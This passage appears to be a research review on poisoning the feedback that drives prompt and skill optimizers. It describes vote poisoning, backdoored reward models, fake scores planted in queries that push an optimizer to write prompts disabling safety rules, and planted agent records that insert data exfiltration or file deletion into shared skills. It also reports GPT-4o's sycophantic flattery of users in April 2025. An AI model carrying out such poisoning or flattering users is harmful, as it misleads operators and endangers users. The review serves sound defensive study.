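Sun and colleagues also tried three existing methods for detecting poisoned data. The most sensitive method found at best 55% of the planted material, and only about one in a thousand of the items it flagged was malicious. It would also have discarded 46% of clean data. An operator who relies on feedback to improve a system could hardly use such a filter.

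### One user with prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, first posted in July 2025) studied a weaker attacker, who could send requests and vote on the answers but couldn't edit them. To get a false statement into the training data, the attacker had to phrase requests so that the model sometimes produced the statement, and then approve only the answers that contained it.

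The main experiments used an open model with seven billion parameters. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 came from the attacker and the rest were ordinary feedback. Hillel and colleagues first measured an upper bound by giving the attacker privileged access to put the false answers straight into the training data. They then repeated the test with the attacker limited to requests and votes.

| Attacker and target | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
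|---|---|---|
| Privileged access, invented animal | 97% false | 93% false |
| Ordinary user, invented animal | 51% to 65% false, from 5% before | No lasting effect |
| Ordinary user, false financial news | 81% false, from 34% before | No lasting effect |
| Ordinary user, insecure code | 53% insecure | 60% insecure |

The 97% figure applies to an attacker who can write to the training set, not to a customer. An ordinary user could make the model choose a false statement from two options, but the model rarely repeated it when asked an open question. Even when the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the open-ended answers contained the falsehood. Real customers would ask open questions, so these lower rates better indicate the danger of planted facts.

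Insecure code was different in that the model could already write it, and the votes only made it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model toward something it can already do is easier than overriding what it has learned. That distinction probably matters for prompts too, because most service rules concern choices between things an assistant can already do. For example, an assistant is already able to approve a refund without asking for proof, so an instruction only has to tell it to.

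The result also depends on the training method. With a second common method, the effect was only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This is much weaker than the 51% to 65% in the main experiment, though Hillel and colleagues call it comparable. The researchers trained only open models, so the results don't show how well a commercial product's own filters would work.

### Does the number of bad votes matter, or their share?

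In the experiment with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 honest ones still produced a success rate of 73%. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They say this is because all the poisoned examples push the weights in the same direction, while honest feedback on other subjects doesn't counteract them.

A prompt optimizer may not work this way, because it reads the data in small batches. Suppose the online shop has 10,000 conversations in a month, and honest customers give 200 of them a thumbs-down. Someone with several accounts adds 50 complaints about the refund check. If the optimizer reads ten conversations at random, it has about a 5% chance of seeing at least one of those complaints. With random sampling, that chance depends heavily on the share of conversations that come from this person.

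But many operators will want the optimizer to concentrate on failures, which excludes the satisfied customers' conversations that would otherwise dilute the attack. The 50 false complaints are only 0.5% of all conversations, but 20% of those with a thumbs-down. If the optimizer reads ten failures, two of them will be false on average, and the chance of at least one is about 90%.

The votes may not look suspicious in the monthly totals either. Thumbs-down rise from 2% to about 2.5% of conversations, which could easily be normal fluctuation. Counting by topic would make the rise easier to spot, but the shop might take a sudden increase in refund complaints as a reason to change the rule.

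Votes can change behavior through prompt optimization, as they did in the weight experiments, but the number of examples needed in those experiments can't be assumed to hold for prompts. An attacker who writes comments can name the rule to change, and so might need far fewer than 100 or 200 examples.

### Paid raters and scoring services

Each judgment from a hired rater has more influence than one from a customer, because the operator collects fewer judgments from raters and trusts them more. The most useful measurements again come from weight training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first use raters' choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the main model.

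In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, a dishonest rater supplied 0.5% of the choices. This reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognizing the safer of two answers from 75% to 44% when the attacker's secret trigger was present. Without the trigger, its accuracy stayed the same even with 10% poisoned data, so an ordinary test would have missed the poisoning. Getting the harmful behavior into the finished model was much harder and required about 5% poisoned data.

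If an operator uses such a reward model as the metric for a prompt optimizer, the corrupted scores reach the optimizer without the second round of training, so the lower figure is more relevant here. But the reward model misjudges answers only when the request contains the trigger. The rater would therefore need a way to get the trigger into the optimizer's queries, for example by also being a customer. That study did not test whether the optimizer would then write a harmful rule.

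The experiment used an existing preference dataset in which the person who wrote each request also ranked the two answers. A second rater would catch more false rankings but make every label more expensive.

An operator that uses an outside scoring service gives the supplier control of the whole metric. Someone who takes over the service can alter every judgment, whereas a customer controls only a few. The supplier might also change its scoring model for legitimate reasons, and the operator would see the scores move without knowing why. Running a copy of a public reward model on its own computers avoids unannounced changes, but the operator still depends on whoever trained the model.

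### Judge models and the text inside traces

Even when a judge model assigns the scores, outsiders may be able to influence them, because the judge reads what they write. MLflow, for example, lets developers create judges that read the agent's input, often a customer's message, along with its output, and grade whether the answer passes. The first experiments on this problem, in October 2025, placed fake feedback inside requests so that the optimizer might mistake it for a real score.

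The attack takes little effort because the attacker only has to send a message. Operators use judges to avoid reading thousands of answers, so they may never look at the one that misled the judge.

Web pages and tool outputs reach the optimizer less directly. If a customer asks the agent to compare two products and the agent opens a review, the optimizer may use that review weeks later as evidence of how the agent should work. GEPA's sample code doesn't record who wrote the text it passes on.

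Whoever wrote the review doesn't need an account with the company, but has to get the agent to open the page. They can't easily predict whether the operator will select that run for optimization. Developers who investigate only low scores could miss the problem, because a manipulated answer may have pleased the customer.

### Public tasks and shared records

An operator with few records of its own may download test questions. Databricks' *Building MLflow Evaluation Datasets* describes a service that can import existing data from common file formats. Anyone who contributed to the downloaded data has then helped write the test questions and perhaps the correct answers.

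Sun and colleagues compare this route with user feedback. In earlier attacks on code models, attackers put malicious samples into public repositories and relied on someone to collect them, without knowing who would use them or when. Feedback lets an attacker choose a particular product, check its behavior after an update and try again. A public collection could reach many companies at once, but the attacker has less control over the outcome. The collection's curators may have inspected it, and many other people can examine it.

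In 2026 researchers tested systems that turn records of many users' agent runs into shared skills, so one user's record can influence other people's agents. A contributor has to run an agent or submit a record, but doesn't have to wait for someone to find a file in a public repository. If a system accepts records in bulk, a person is unlikely to read each one.

### When honest feedback misleads

Even an operator that excluded every attacker would have to decide which feedback to follow. Liu and colleagues studied two large collections of conversations with language models and found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than a random sample. They read some of these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In one collection, many of the praised answers came from *jailbreaking* attempts, which try to get a model to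 ignore its safety rules.

Some of these users were trying to manipulate the conversation, but they weren't necessarily trying to change the product for everyone. Their praise was sincere in that they got what they wanted, but an optimizer that treats praise as proof of a good answer would learn the wrong thing from it. However, the difference in toxicity was small, and refusals made up less than 3% of the answers, with no meaningful difference between praised and criticized ones. The finding is a reason to check positive feedback, but it doesn't show that most of it is bad.

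Liu and colleagues also tested whether the content of complaints helps improve a model. It helped with short questions people had designed for testing, but not with longer, more complex ones. They concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for learning.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute this conclusion. They had models revise answers with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it did not, and the smaller model resolved 53% and 26%. An operator that ignored user feedback would lose a considerable benefit.

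They attribute the earlier disappointing results largely to judge models. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. These figures are uncertain because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic check of whether a real problem had been solved. In a cleaner test with deliberately damaged answers, the judge did better, but chose correctly only 55% of the time for the larger model.

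This is a problem for an update gate that relies on a judge. A judge that can't recognize a user's genuine correction may reject useful changes, and its approval is weak evidence that a correction is safe. The problem might be worse when the same kind of model writes and judges the new prompt, since Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges did less well on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

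Even a correct complaint may not apply to other people. In the real conversations, a model classified only 48% of the complaints as relevant to everyone who asked the same question. Someone may reasonably ask for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, but a prompt optimizer could turn that request into a rule for all customers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem on a much larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made the model more *sycophantic*, or too inclined to please users. The model flattered them and also confirmed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

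OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a model update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a new training signal. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the votes alone may not have caused the sycophancy. The account describes no attacker, and the update changed the model's weights rather than its prompt.

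The problem got past several tests. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' reaction was positive. None of its release checks tested for sycophancy.

A test that screens changes to an optimized prompt can fail in the same way if it also relies on customers' approval. More customers would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct its bias.

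By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It first changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm before engineers could restore the old model. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

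## October 2025: the first tests of poisoned queries, scores and fake feedback

OpenAI's sycophantic update went wrong without an attacker, but in October 2025 Zhao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft posted what they describe as the first systematic study of deliberate attacks on prompt optimizers. It appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They asked whether an outsider could make an optimizer write a system prompt that leads the target model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They also compared how much influence the outsider gains through the query channel and through the feedback channel.

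### The setup

The requests came from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests in many categories that researchers use to test whether models refuse. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 100 of them to training and 300 to testing. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 was both the target model and the optimizer. The starting system prompt was a one-sentence instruction to be a helpful assistant. TextGrad, which passes written criticism back from the answer to the prompt, then updated the prompt 50 times, using a batch of ten queries each time. In most runs all ten were harmful, so each of the 100 training requests would have come up about five times.

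The test requests were plain, with no tricks to get around the model's refusals. A classifier built for HarmBench and some fixed rules labeled each answer as harmful or not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers labeled harmful. Under the starting prompt, it was 7% or 8% (a little over 20 of the 300 requests).

The main result of each run is the change in ASR:

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR₅₀) − ASR₀

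ASR₀ is the rate under the starting prompt, and ASR₁ to ASR₅₀ are the rates after each update. Zhao and colleagues took the maximum because there is no standard number of updates to run, so an operator might stop after any of them. ΔASR therefore reflects the worst point at which an operator could stop. The paper describes no update gate in these runs, so each rewrite apparently took effect regardless of how it changed the score.

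| What the attacker supplies | Metric whose scores the optimizer reads | Starting ASR | Highest ASR | ΔASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | Helpfulness | 7% | 5% | −0.02 |
| Harmful queries | Beaver, a different reward model | 8% | 24% | +0.16 |
| Harmful queries | Correctness | 8% | 27% | +0.18 |
| Harmful queries and all scores | Harmfulness, passed off as helpfulness | 7% | 54% | +0.48 |
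| The same, with Trace as optimizer | Harmfulness, passed off as helpfulness | 8% | 53% | +0.45 |
| Harmful queries containing fake scores | Helpfulness | 7% | 30% | +0.23 |
| Harmful queries containing fake scores | Correctness | 8% | 56% | +0.48 |
| Fake scores, with only 10% of queries from HarmBench | Helpfulness | 8% | 18% | +0.10 |
| Harmful queries containing fake scores, each query marked off | Helpfulness | 7% | 15% | +0.07 |

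Some rows differ by 0.01 from the subtraction because of rounding.

### Harmful queries under three metrics

In the first run the attacker supplied only harmful queries. The scores were helpfulness ratings from a public reward model, which also rates correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The helpfulness score rose from 0.55 to an average of 0.61, but the target model became safer. After the first batch the optimizer wrote a prompt that put safety first and told the model not to fulfill harmful requests, although its only instruction was to improve helpfulness.

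This result is stronger than it looks, because the −0.02 is based on the highest, and so least favorable, of the 50 readings. That reading was 5%, so every prompt in the run did better than the starting prompt. If the run had left safety unchanged, there would normally have been a small increase.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the helpfulness rating had protected the system because it partly measures harmlessness too. The people whose choices train a reward model may well prefer a polite refusal of a dangerous request to a compliant answer. Here is how that could work, with invented scores:

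| Answer to a harmful request | Score if the metric also values harmlessness | Score if it values only content |
|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Accurate, compliant answer | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Even scores that nobody has falsified can lead an optimizer to encourage refusals if it uses the first column, or to discourage them if it uses the second.

To test the idea, they repeated the run with two metrics that they expected to be less tied to safety: the correctness rating from the same reward model, and Beaver, a reward model from a different research group. The highest ASR rose to 27% and 24%, respectively. The queries, optimizer and target model were unchanged, so the metric most likely caused the difference. The optimizer's own caution can't fully explain the first result, because GPT-4.1 was the optimizer in all three runs and the ASR still rose in the other two.

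The evidence is still indirect. A more direct test would be to pair a refusal with a compliant answer for each of a set of harmful requests, then check which one each metric scores higher. An operator can do this in an afternoon, without an optimizer, before choosing a metric.

A careful developer could easily make this mistake, because correctness sounds stricter and more objective than helpfulness. The online shop from the earlier example might choose "was the customer's problem solved?", which also measures content and has no obvious place for a justified refusal.

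The table doesn't show how much the harmful queries contributed to these two increases, because it has no run with ordinary queries and the correctness metric. A prompt tuned to give correct answers about cooking or tax might also make the model less likely to refuse. If so, an operator who filtered out every harmful query would still have the problem. If the harmful queries were necessary, filtering would help considerably.

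### Harmfulness scores passed off as helpfulness

Next, Zhao and colleagues also gave the attacker control of the metric, as if someone had taken over the scoring service. The optimizer's instruction was still to improve helpfulness, but the scores it received measured how harmful each answer was.

The highest attack success rate was 54%, or about 160 of the 300 test requests. The prompt that produced it told the target model to ignore its internal safety rules. Nobody had suggested this instruction in words. The optimizer used the scores to write instructions that would produce more of the high-scoring answers.

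The optimizer had few harmful answers to learn from at first. With an ASR of 7%, a batch of ten harmful queries produces no harmful answer about half the time (0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). If the score was 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, about half of the earliest batches would have contained only zeros. A single high score in a later batch would then stand out, and once a new prompt led to more harmful answers, the following batches would contain more high scores to steer the optimizer in the same direction.

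Zhao and colleagues repeated the attack with Trace, which gives its optimizer a record of the execution, and the highest ASR was 53%. They conclude that the attack works with different optimizers. That seems right for optimization methods, but GPT-4.1 wrote the prompts in both cases.

The two runs differ more in their average scores. In both, the starting score equals the starting ASR, so the optimizer apparently used the same measure of harm as the researchers' test. With TextGrad the average score was 0.18. If every prompt had an ASR of either 7% or 54%, about a quarter of the prompts were dangerous. With Trace the average was 0.08, the same as at the start. One or two prompts near 53% would raise the average of 50 prompts by 0.01 or 0.02, so Trace probably produced very few of them, unless many other prompts were safer than the original.

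An operator who stopped Trace at a random update would therefore probably have ended up with a fairly safe prompt. But most operators would keep the prompt with the best score, which here is the most harmful one. An update gate that relies on a hijacked metric keeps the attacker's best result from 50 attempts, even if it occurred only once.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing several independent metrics as a defense, but leave that to future work.

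### Fake scores inside the queries

The most important experiment is probably the one in which the attacker could only send requests, because sending requests to a public assistant doesn't require the break-in or accomplice needed to take over a scoring service.

The attacker added text resembling a score to each training query, choosing the fake scores to make harmful answers look successful. The genuine helpfulness scores were left unchanged. Even so, the highest ASR rose to 30%, compared with 5% for the same queries without the fake scores. The prompt that reached 30% told the target model to do what users asked and to refuse as little as possible.

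The attack works because the software stores queries, answers and scores separately but joins them into one text for the optimizer. In that text, a score typed by a customer looks much like one from the reward model. If two scores seem to belong to the same answer, nothing in the text identifies which one came from the operator.

A bookkeeper would have the same difficulty if someone retyped expense forms as continuous prose. The word "approved" counts only in the manager's box on the form, but without the boxes, an employee who wrote it in the description of a purchase might get the money.

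The target model and the reward model presumably also read the fake scores in the queries, which might have affected the answers or the genuine scores. The experiment doesn't measure these effects separately. But marking off the queries for the optimizer removed most of the increase, which suggests that the main cause was the optimizer treating the fake scores as genuine.

The attacker has to know roughly which requests will lead to harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues consider this realistic because anyone can test requests on a public assistant and note the results. But this testing involves sending a number of harmful requests, and an operator that watches for them may notice the account before the optimizer reads anything from it.

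### Combining fake scores with the correctness metric

The highest ASR in the whole study, 56%, came from a run with fake scores and the correctness metric. Zhao and colleagues call this a strong compounding effect. A comparison of the four relevant runs suggests that the two effects mostly just add up:

| ΔASR | Without fake scores | With fake scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness metric | −0.02 | +0.23 | 0.25 |
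| Correctness metric | +0.18 | +0.48 | 0.30 |

Changing the metric alone adds 0.20, and the fake scores alone add 0.25. Adding both to the first run's −0.02 would give 0.43, while the observed value was 0.48. The 0.05 difference could easily come from variation between runs. An operator who corrected one of the two problems would therefore probably still have much of the other.

Zhao and colleagues also point out that 56% is higher than the 54% they got when the attacker controlled every genuine score. The gap is about six of the 300 test requests, and each figure has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the difference is too small to show that fake scores are the stronger attack. It is still remarkable that an attacker who only sent requests did about as well as one who controlled the genuine scores.

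### Would an operator notice?

The average helpfulness score was 0.57 with the fake scores and 0.61 without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a drop like this could warn the operator of an attack.

It would be a weak warning in practice, because the operator doesn't know what the score would have been without the attack. A rise from 0.55 to 0.57 looks like a modest success. With the correctness metric, the results barely differ (0.54 with fake scores and 0.55 without), even though the run with fake scores produced the most dangerous prompt. In the run with only 10% harmful queries, the average was 0.60.

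A small set of harmful test requests would be a much better alarm, because the ASR at least tripled at some point in most of these runs. The operator has to keep the test set and its scoring separate from the traffic and the metric that the optimizer uses.

### One harmful query in ten

A company's traffic is unlikely to consist entirely of harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which 90% of the queries came from WildGuardMix, a collection they describe as mostly harmless, and 10% came from HarmBench. The highest attack success rate was 18%, an increase of 10 percentage points.

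They compare this with the −0.02 of the first run and conclude that the attack still works when most of the data are harmless. But the two runs differ in both the fake scores and the mix of queries. The right comparison would be a run with the same 90/10 mix and no fake scores, which the table doesn't include.

The omission matters because, in the first run, a batch full of harmful requests led the optimizer to write strong safety rules. With a 90/10 mix, a batch of ten contains one harmful request on average, and about a third of randomly drawn batches contain none (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). This mix is much less likely to lead the optimizer to write safety rules, and more likely to lead it to write rules that make the assistant obliging, so the ASR might have risen somewhat even without fake scores.

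So the fake scores may account for all of the 0.10 or only part of it. They could even account for more than 0.10 if the harmless queries alone would have made the model safer. The experiment shows that an operator can end up with a less safe prompt under these conditions, but not how much of the damage an attacker with 10% of the traffic can cause.

Ten percent is also a large share for one person to supply in a popular product. It is more realistic if the optimizer reads only failures or another small selection, as the example of the shop's complaints showed.

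### Marking where each query begins and ends

Zhao and colleagues propose a simple defense in which the software places a tag before and after each query when it assembles the text for the optimizer. The tags mark everything between them as part of the query, including any score that a customer wrote there.

With this change, ΔASR fell from 0.23 to 0.07 and the highest ASR from 30% to 15%. The average helpfulness score was 0.61, the same as without an attack, so the defense's only visible drawback was a few extra tokens. One resulting prompt included instructions for the target model to be ethical and to follow the law and the platform's guidelines.

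The defense is worth using because it adds almost no overhead, but it didn't restore the original level of safety. The defended run's highest ASR was still three times the 5% peak without fake scores. Measured by ΔASR, the tags removed 0.16 of the 0.25 that the fake scores had added, a little under two thirds. Zhao and colleagues say their measures reduce the attack but don't fully prevent it.

The tests of the tags used only the helpfulness metric, which already favored safety. Nobody knows how well the tags would work with the correctness metric, where the fake scores raised the ASR to 56%. Even if the tags removed every effect of the fake scores, that run should still show an increase of about 0.18 from the metric alone.

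The paper also reports no test against an attacker who adapts to the markers. Someone who knows or guesses the tags could put imitations in a query to make the boundary appear to be somewhere else. The software could remove the imitations or use unpredictable tags that change with every run. Web programmers routinely take such precautions against similar problems with user input, but a language model may not enforce a boundary as strictly as a conventional program does. It might correctly identify a fake score as part of the query and still let it influence the new prompt.

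Many optimizers may already have something like this defense. For instance, the request that Melcer and colleagues printed in full used tags to separate its parts. Results from such an optimizer should be closer to those of the defended run than the undefended one, though the details of the format probably matter.

Tags can't protect against false feedback that arrives through the proper channel. If an attacker controls the scoring service, the harmful score arrives where a real score would. The refund complaints in the shop example also came through the thumbs-down button, so tags would correctly label them as user ratings.

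### How much of an increase could be luck?

Taking the highest of 50 readings inflates every ΔASR in the study, just as keeping the best of many candidate prompts inflates the apparent gain.

Suppose that optimization had no effect on safety and the true ASR remained at 7% throughout. A test with 300 requests has a standard error of

√(0.07 × 0.93 / 300) ≈ 0.015

The largest of 50 independent, normally distributed readings is on average about 2.25 standard errors, or 0.03 here, above the mean. An optimizer that had no effect on safety would therefore get a ΔASR of about +0.03.

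The true bias is probably smaller because the readings are not independent. Every prompt faced the same 300 requests. If the sample happens to contain many requests that GPT-4.1 tends to answer, then all the readings are too high, including the one for the starting prompt, and the error cancels in the subtraction. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two readings, the bias shrinks to about

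0.03 × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 it would be 0.02. Successive prompts also resemble each other, since each one revises the last, so 50 readings give fewer than 50 independent chances of an extreme value. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. This removes most of the randomness between repeated answers to the same question.

A bias of 0.02 or 0.03 can't explain increases of 0.16 to 0.48, but it matters more for the smaller ones. After a correction, the defended run's increase of 0.07 might be closer to 0.05, and the increase of 0.10 in the run with 10% harmful queries might be closer to 0.07 or 0.08. Both would still be increases, but the uncertainty would be large relative to their size.

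Another problem is that the calculation covers only measurement error. Repeating the same experiment might produce a different prompt, because an early rule shapes all later revisions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the process is random, yet the table gives a single figure per setting and no range across repeated runs. The difference between 0.23 and 0.48 is large enough that it is probably real, but there is no reason to assume a real difference between 0.16 and 0.18, or between 0.45 and 0.48.

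The study also reports the share of updates after which the ASR was higher than before, which was meant to help with this randomness but is of little use. The share was 49% in the harmless first run and 44% in the run with fake scores, where the ASR reached 30%. The highest share in any run was 59%. If each of 49 comparisons were a coin toss, the standard error would be 7 percentage points, so all these figures are within about one and a half standard errors of 50%. The share would hardly change if a prompt became dangerous in a few large steps and its ASR then varied slightly in both directions.

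### How far the results apply to other systems

Every run in the October 2025 version of the study used GPT-4.1 as both optimizer and target model. A different optimizer might be better at recognizing a fake score, or might refuse to write a prompt that tells another model to ignore its safety rules. A different target model might disregard such a prompt. Because the same model filled both roles, the experiments can't show whether changing the optimizer or the target would make more difference.

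The starting prompt also contained no safety rules, so the optimizer could add permissive instructions without having to delete a prohibition. Most companies' prompts contain explicit restrictions. An optimizer might be less likely to remove a rule that someone evidently wrote on purpose, but the experiments provide no evidence either way.

However, an optimizer is probably more cautious about harmful requests than about a shop's refund policy, so the attack success rates in these experiments may underestimate how easily feedback could change an ordinary business rule.

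No outside group appears to have repeated the experiments on newer models. *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?* (imranahamed, 2026) describes a small test of a related question, whether ordinary optimization makes agents more vulnerable to prompt injection. The results were inconclusive, with only five user tasks per setting, and imranahamed withdrew a ranking of three optimizers after further runs.

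The closest later study, *CPInj* (Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues, July 2026), concerns a different kind of attacker. It examines a version of TextGrad for organizations that want to improve a prompt together without sharing their data. Each participant optimizes the prompt on its own computers and sends only the new text to a central server. The server merges the texts into one prompt, usually by having a model summarize them, and sends it back to everyone for the next round.

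In the main experiments one of three participants was malicious and submitted prompts designed to cause subtle mistakes. This attacker writes a candidate prompt directly, while the attacker in the 2025 study had to influence the optimizer through queries or scores. The outcome is also different, since Liao and colleagues measured how many questions the target model answered correctly. Their results on two of the five tasks were as follows:

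| Model | Medical research questions, without and with attack | Competition mathematics, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% → 51% | 67% → 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% → 17% | 82% → 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81% → 18% | 79% → 75% |

The damage varied greatly between models and tasks, and the model that did best on a task without an attack did not reliably hold up best under attack. Small differences in these results mean little. Two older attacks, included for comparison, sometimes appeared to improve accuracy, in one case by nine points, which is more likely noise than a benefit.

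The study's new finding is that a malicious instruction can survive several rounds of merging and honest revision. Because malicious instructions lowered their scores, the other two participants' optimizers often diluted the older attacks, but not the new one, which Liao and colleagues had designed to survive rewriting. Filters that check each submitted prompt for signs of an attack gave uneven protection. With one filter, Gemini's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 27%, lower than the 44% without any filter.

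The attack also weakened as the number of honest participants grew. But on the medical questions, it still lowered accuracy when only about one participant in fifteen was malicious.

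## 2026: agents that turn shared records into skills

The organizations in Liao and colleagues' experiments exchanged finished prompts. In 2026, researchers built systems that instead pool records of what agents did and let an optimizer write shared instructions from them. Contributors to these pools never submit an instruction that a reviewer could reject.

### From one prompt to a library of skills

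A system prompt is sent with every request, so it has little room for detailed directions about particular tasks. An agent with skills gets a list of short descriptions and loads a skill's full text, usually a file named SKILL.md, when the description fits the task. A bad rule in a skill therefore affects fewer requests than one in a system prompt, but many people's agents may load the same file.

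GEPA and SkillOpt each improve a single text. An optimizer that maintains a library of skill files also has to decide which file a *trajectory* concerns, and whether its lesson belongs there or in a new file. A trajectory is the record of one agent run, including the task, steps, observations and outcome. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out that when trajectories come from many users, the result depends on both the quality of the updates and control over how they spread.

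### SkillClaw: one pool for many users

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, describe a system from Alibaba in which many users' agents feed one library. They wanted to stop agents from solving the same problem over and over. An agent may find out by trial and error that a tool expects a date in a certain format, but the next user's agent starts from nothing. One cycle works as follows:

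1. Each agent uploads its sessions, including the request, the tool calls, any errors, the user's replies and the final answer.
2. A language model summarizes each session, and the software groups the sessions by the skill they used. Sessions that used no skill form a group of their own.
3. For each group, the optimizer compares successes with failures. It then refines the skill, creates a new one or skips the group.
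4. At night, idle users' computers run the old and new versions on tasks from that day, and a model compares the outcomes.
5. If the new version did better, every agent receives it the next day.

Under its instructions, the optimizer must treat the current skill as correct, leave alone whatever the successful sessions support, and skip an edit when in doubt. It may not change a web address or file path unless the evidence clearly shows that the value has changed, for example when several sessions fail with the old value and succeed with a new one. This exception is sensible because services do move, but it also means a few similar records can override a fact already in the skill.

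In a six-day simulation with eight users, scores rose in all four reported categories, for instance from 54.0% to 60.3% on social tasks such as summarizing messages. Some of the gains apparently didn't come from new instructions. The score for search tasks rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after a night in which the optimizer proposed nothing and the software only retested the existing skills. The entire rise in the safety category, from 24% to 32%, also followed such a retest. Because test results varied by several points on identical skills, an update can pass by luck, as with SkillOpt. Ma and colleagues argue that the library can't get worse because it accepts only improvements, which would be true if the test were exact.

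The public version of the software makes this pre-publication test optional and leaves it off by default, according to the project's documentation (AMAP-ML, *SkillClaw*). The standard engine puts accepted updates directly into the shared library. In the sample configuration that turns the test on, one approval from one participating computer is enough to publish an update.

Joining a group requires access to its storage, so a contributor isn't necessarily an anonymous member of the public. AMAP-ML also lists a command for uploading local skills. A malicious member who could use it would presumably publish a bad skill directly instead of poisoning records. The attack described below matters most where the operator has blocked direct uploads.

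### Trace2Skill: separate analysts, then merging

*Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from tasks with known answers instead of users' sessions. An agent attempts every task with the same initial skill, and the software sorts the trajectories into successes and failures.

Separate language-model analysts handle the failed and successful runs. The error analyst can open the files, compare the agent's output with the correct one and try out a small fix. It discards failures it can't explain. The success analyst reads each successful run once and notes which habits seem to have helped. Each analysis covers one run and ends in a proposed edit to the skill.

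A model then merges the edits in groups of up to B, and merges the results the same way until one edit remains. For m edits, this takes ⌈log_B m⌉ levels. In one run, 323 edits went through four levels. The model is instructed to treat similar edits from several analyses as evidence of a systematic property of the task, and to prioritize them over one-off fixes.

The method works well on ordinary data. With the larger of two Qwen models, it raised the success rate of Anthropic's spreadsheet skill from 48.3% to 69.8% on new tasks. The most common lesson, to recalculate formulas after writing them, appeared in 55% of the proposed edits. Skills written from one model's runs often helped other models, so a bad rule could presumably spread to other models just as easily.

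### What a planted record has to get through

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, August 2026) tests an attack called PoisonedEvolution on both systems. The attacker can read the existing skills and contribute a few records, but can't edit a skill or see other people's records, the filters or the optimizer's instructions.

In SkillClaw, the attacker could be a user with one or more accounts. Trace2Skill has no pool that users write to, so an attacker would have to contribute tasks, tamper with the software that logs the runs, or control something the agent reads while working.

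Chen and colleagues name three conditions for success. *Inclusion* means that the planted record passes the filters and reaches the optimizer. *Attribution* means that the optimizer credits the attacker's behavior as useful, either because it seems to explain a success or because its absence seems to explain a failure. *Realization* means that the behavior survives summarizing and merging and appears in the finished skill. The overall probability is a product:

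P(success) = P(inclusion) × P(attribution, if included) × P(realization, if credited)

Suppose the online shop's assistants shared a skill for refunds, and someone contributed a session in which the assistant paid without asking for an order number and the customer was delighted. The session meets the condition of inclusion if it ends up among the refund records. For the attack to work, the optimizer must then attribute the customer's delight to the missing check, although the assistant's friendly tone could explain it just as well. The final text must also include a specific instruction about order numbers, because the attacker gains little if merging reduces the lesson to "be flexible".

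Attribution is the hardest of the three for an attacker to achieve, because the planted record has to look like useful experience. In one test, the unwanted behavior reached the skill in 8 of 25 trials when the researchers mentioned it in the records without connecting it to the outcome, and in all 25 when they presented it as the reason the task succeeded.

The behavior also had to fit the work. A version that was part of the main spreadsheet task succeeded in 25 of 25 trials, while one attached to a side message never succeeded. The two versions differed in more than one way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reason. But the optimizers evidently do screen for relevance, and an attacker who can read the existing skill is well placed to write something that passes.

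### Three poisoned records in thirty

The main experiment on SkillClaw used a spreadsheet skill. Chen and colleagues tested four behaviors with six optimizer models, and ran 25 trials for each combination. In each trial, the optimizer ran for one cycle on 27 ordinary records and three planted ones. A trial counted as a success if a fixed text rule found the behavior in newly added parts of the skill. On Trace2Skill they also used three planted records in 30, with 150 trials for each behavior.

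| Type of harm the planted behavior represents | SkillClaw | Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside address | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Deleting source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Installing software from the attacker's source | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Turning off security checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| All four | 546 of 600 (91.0%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

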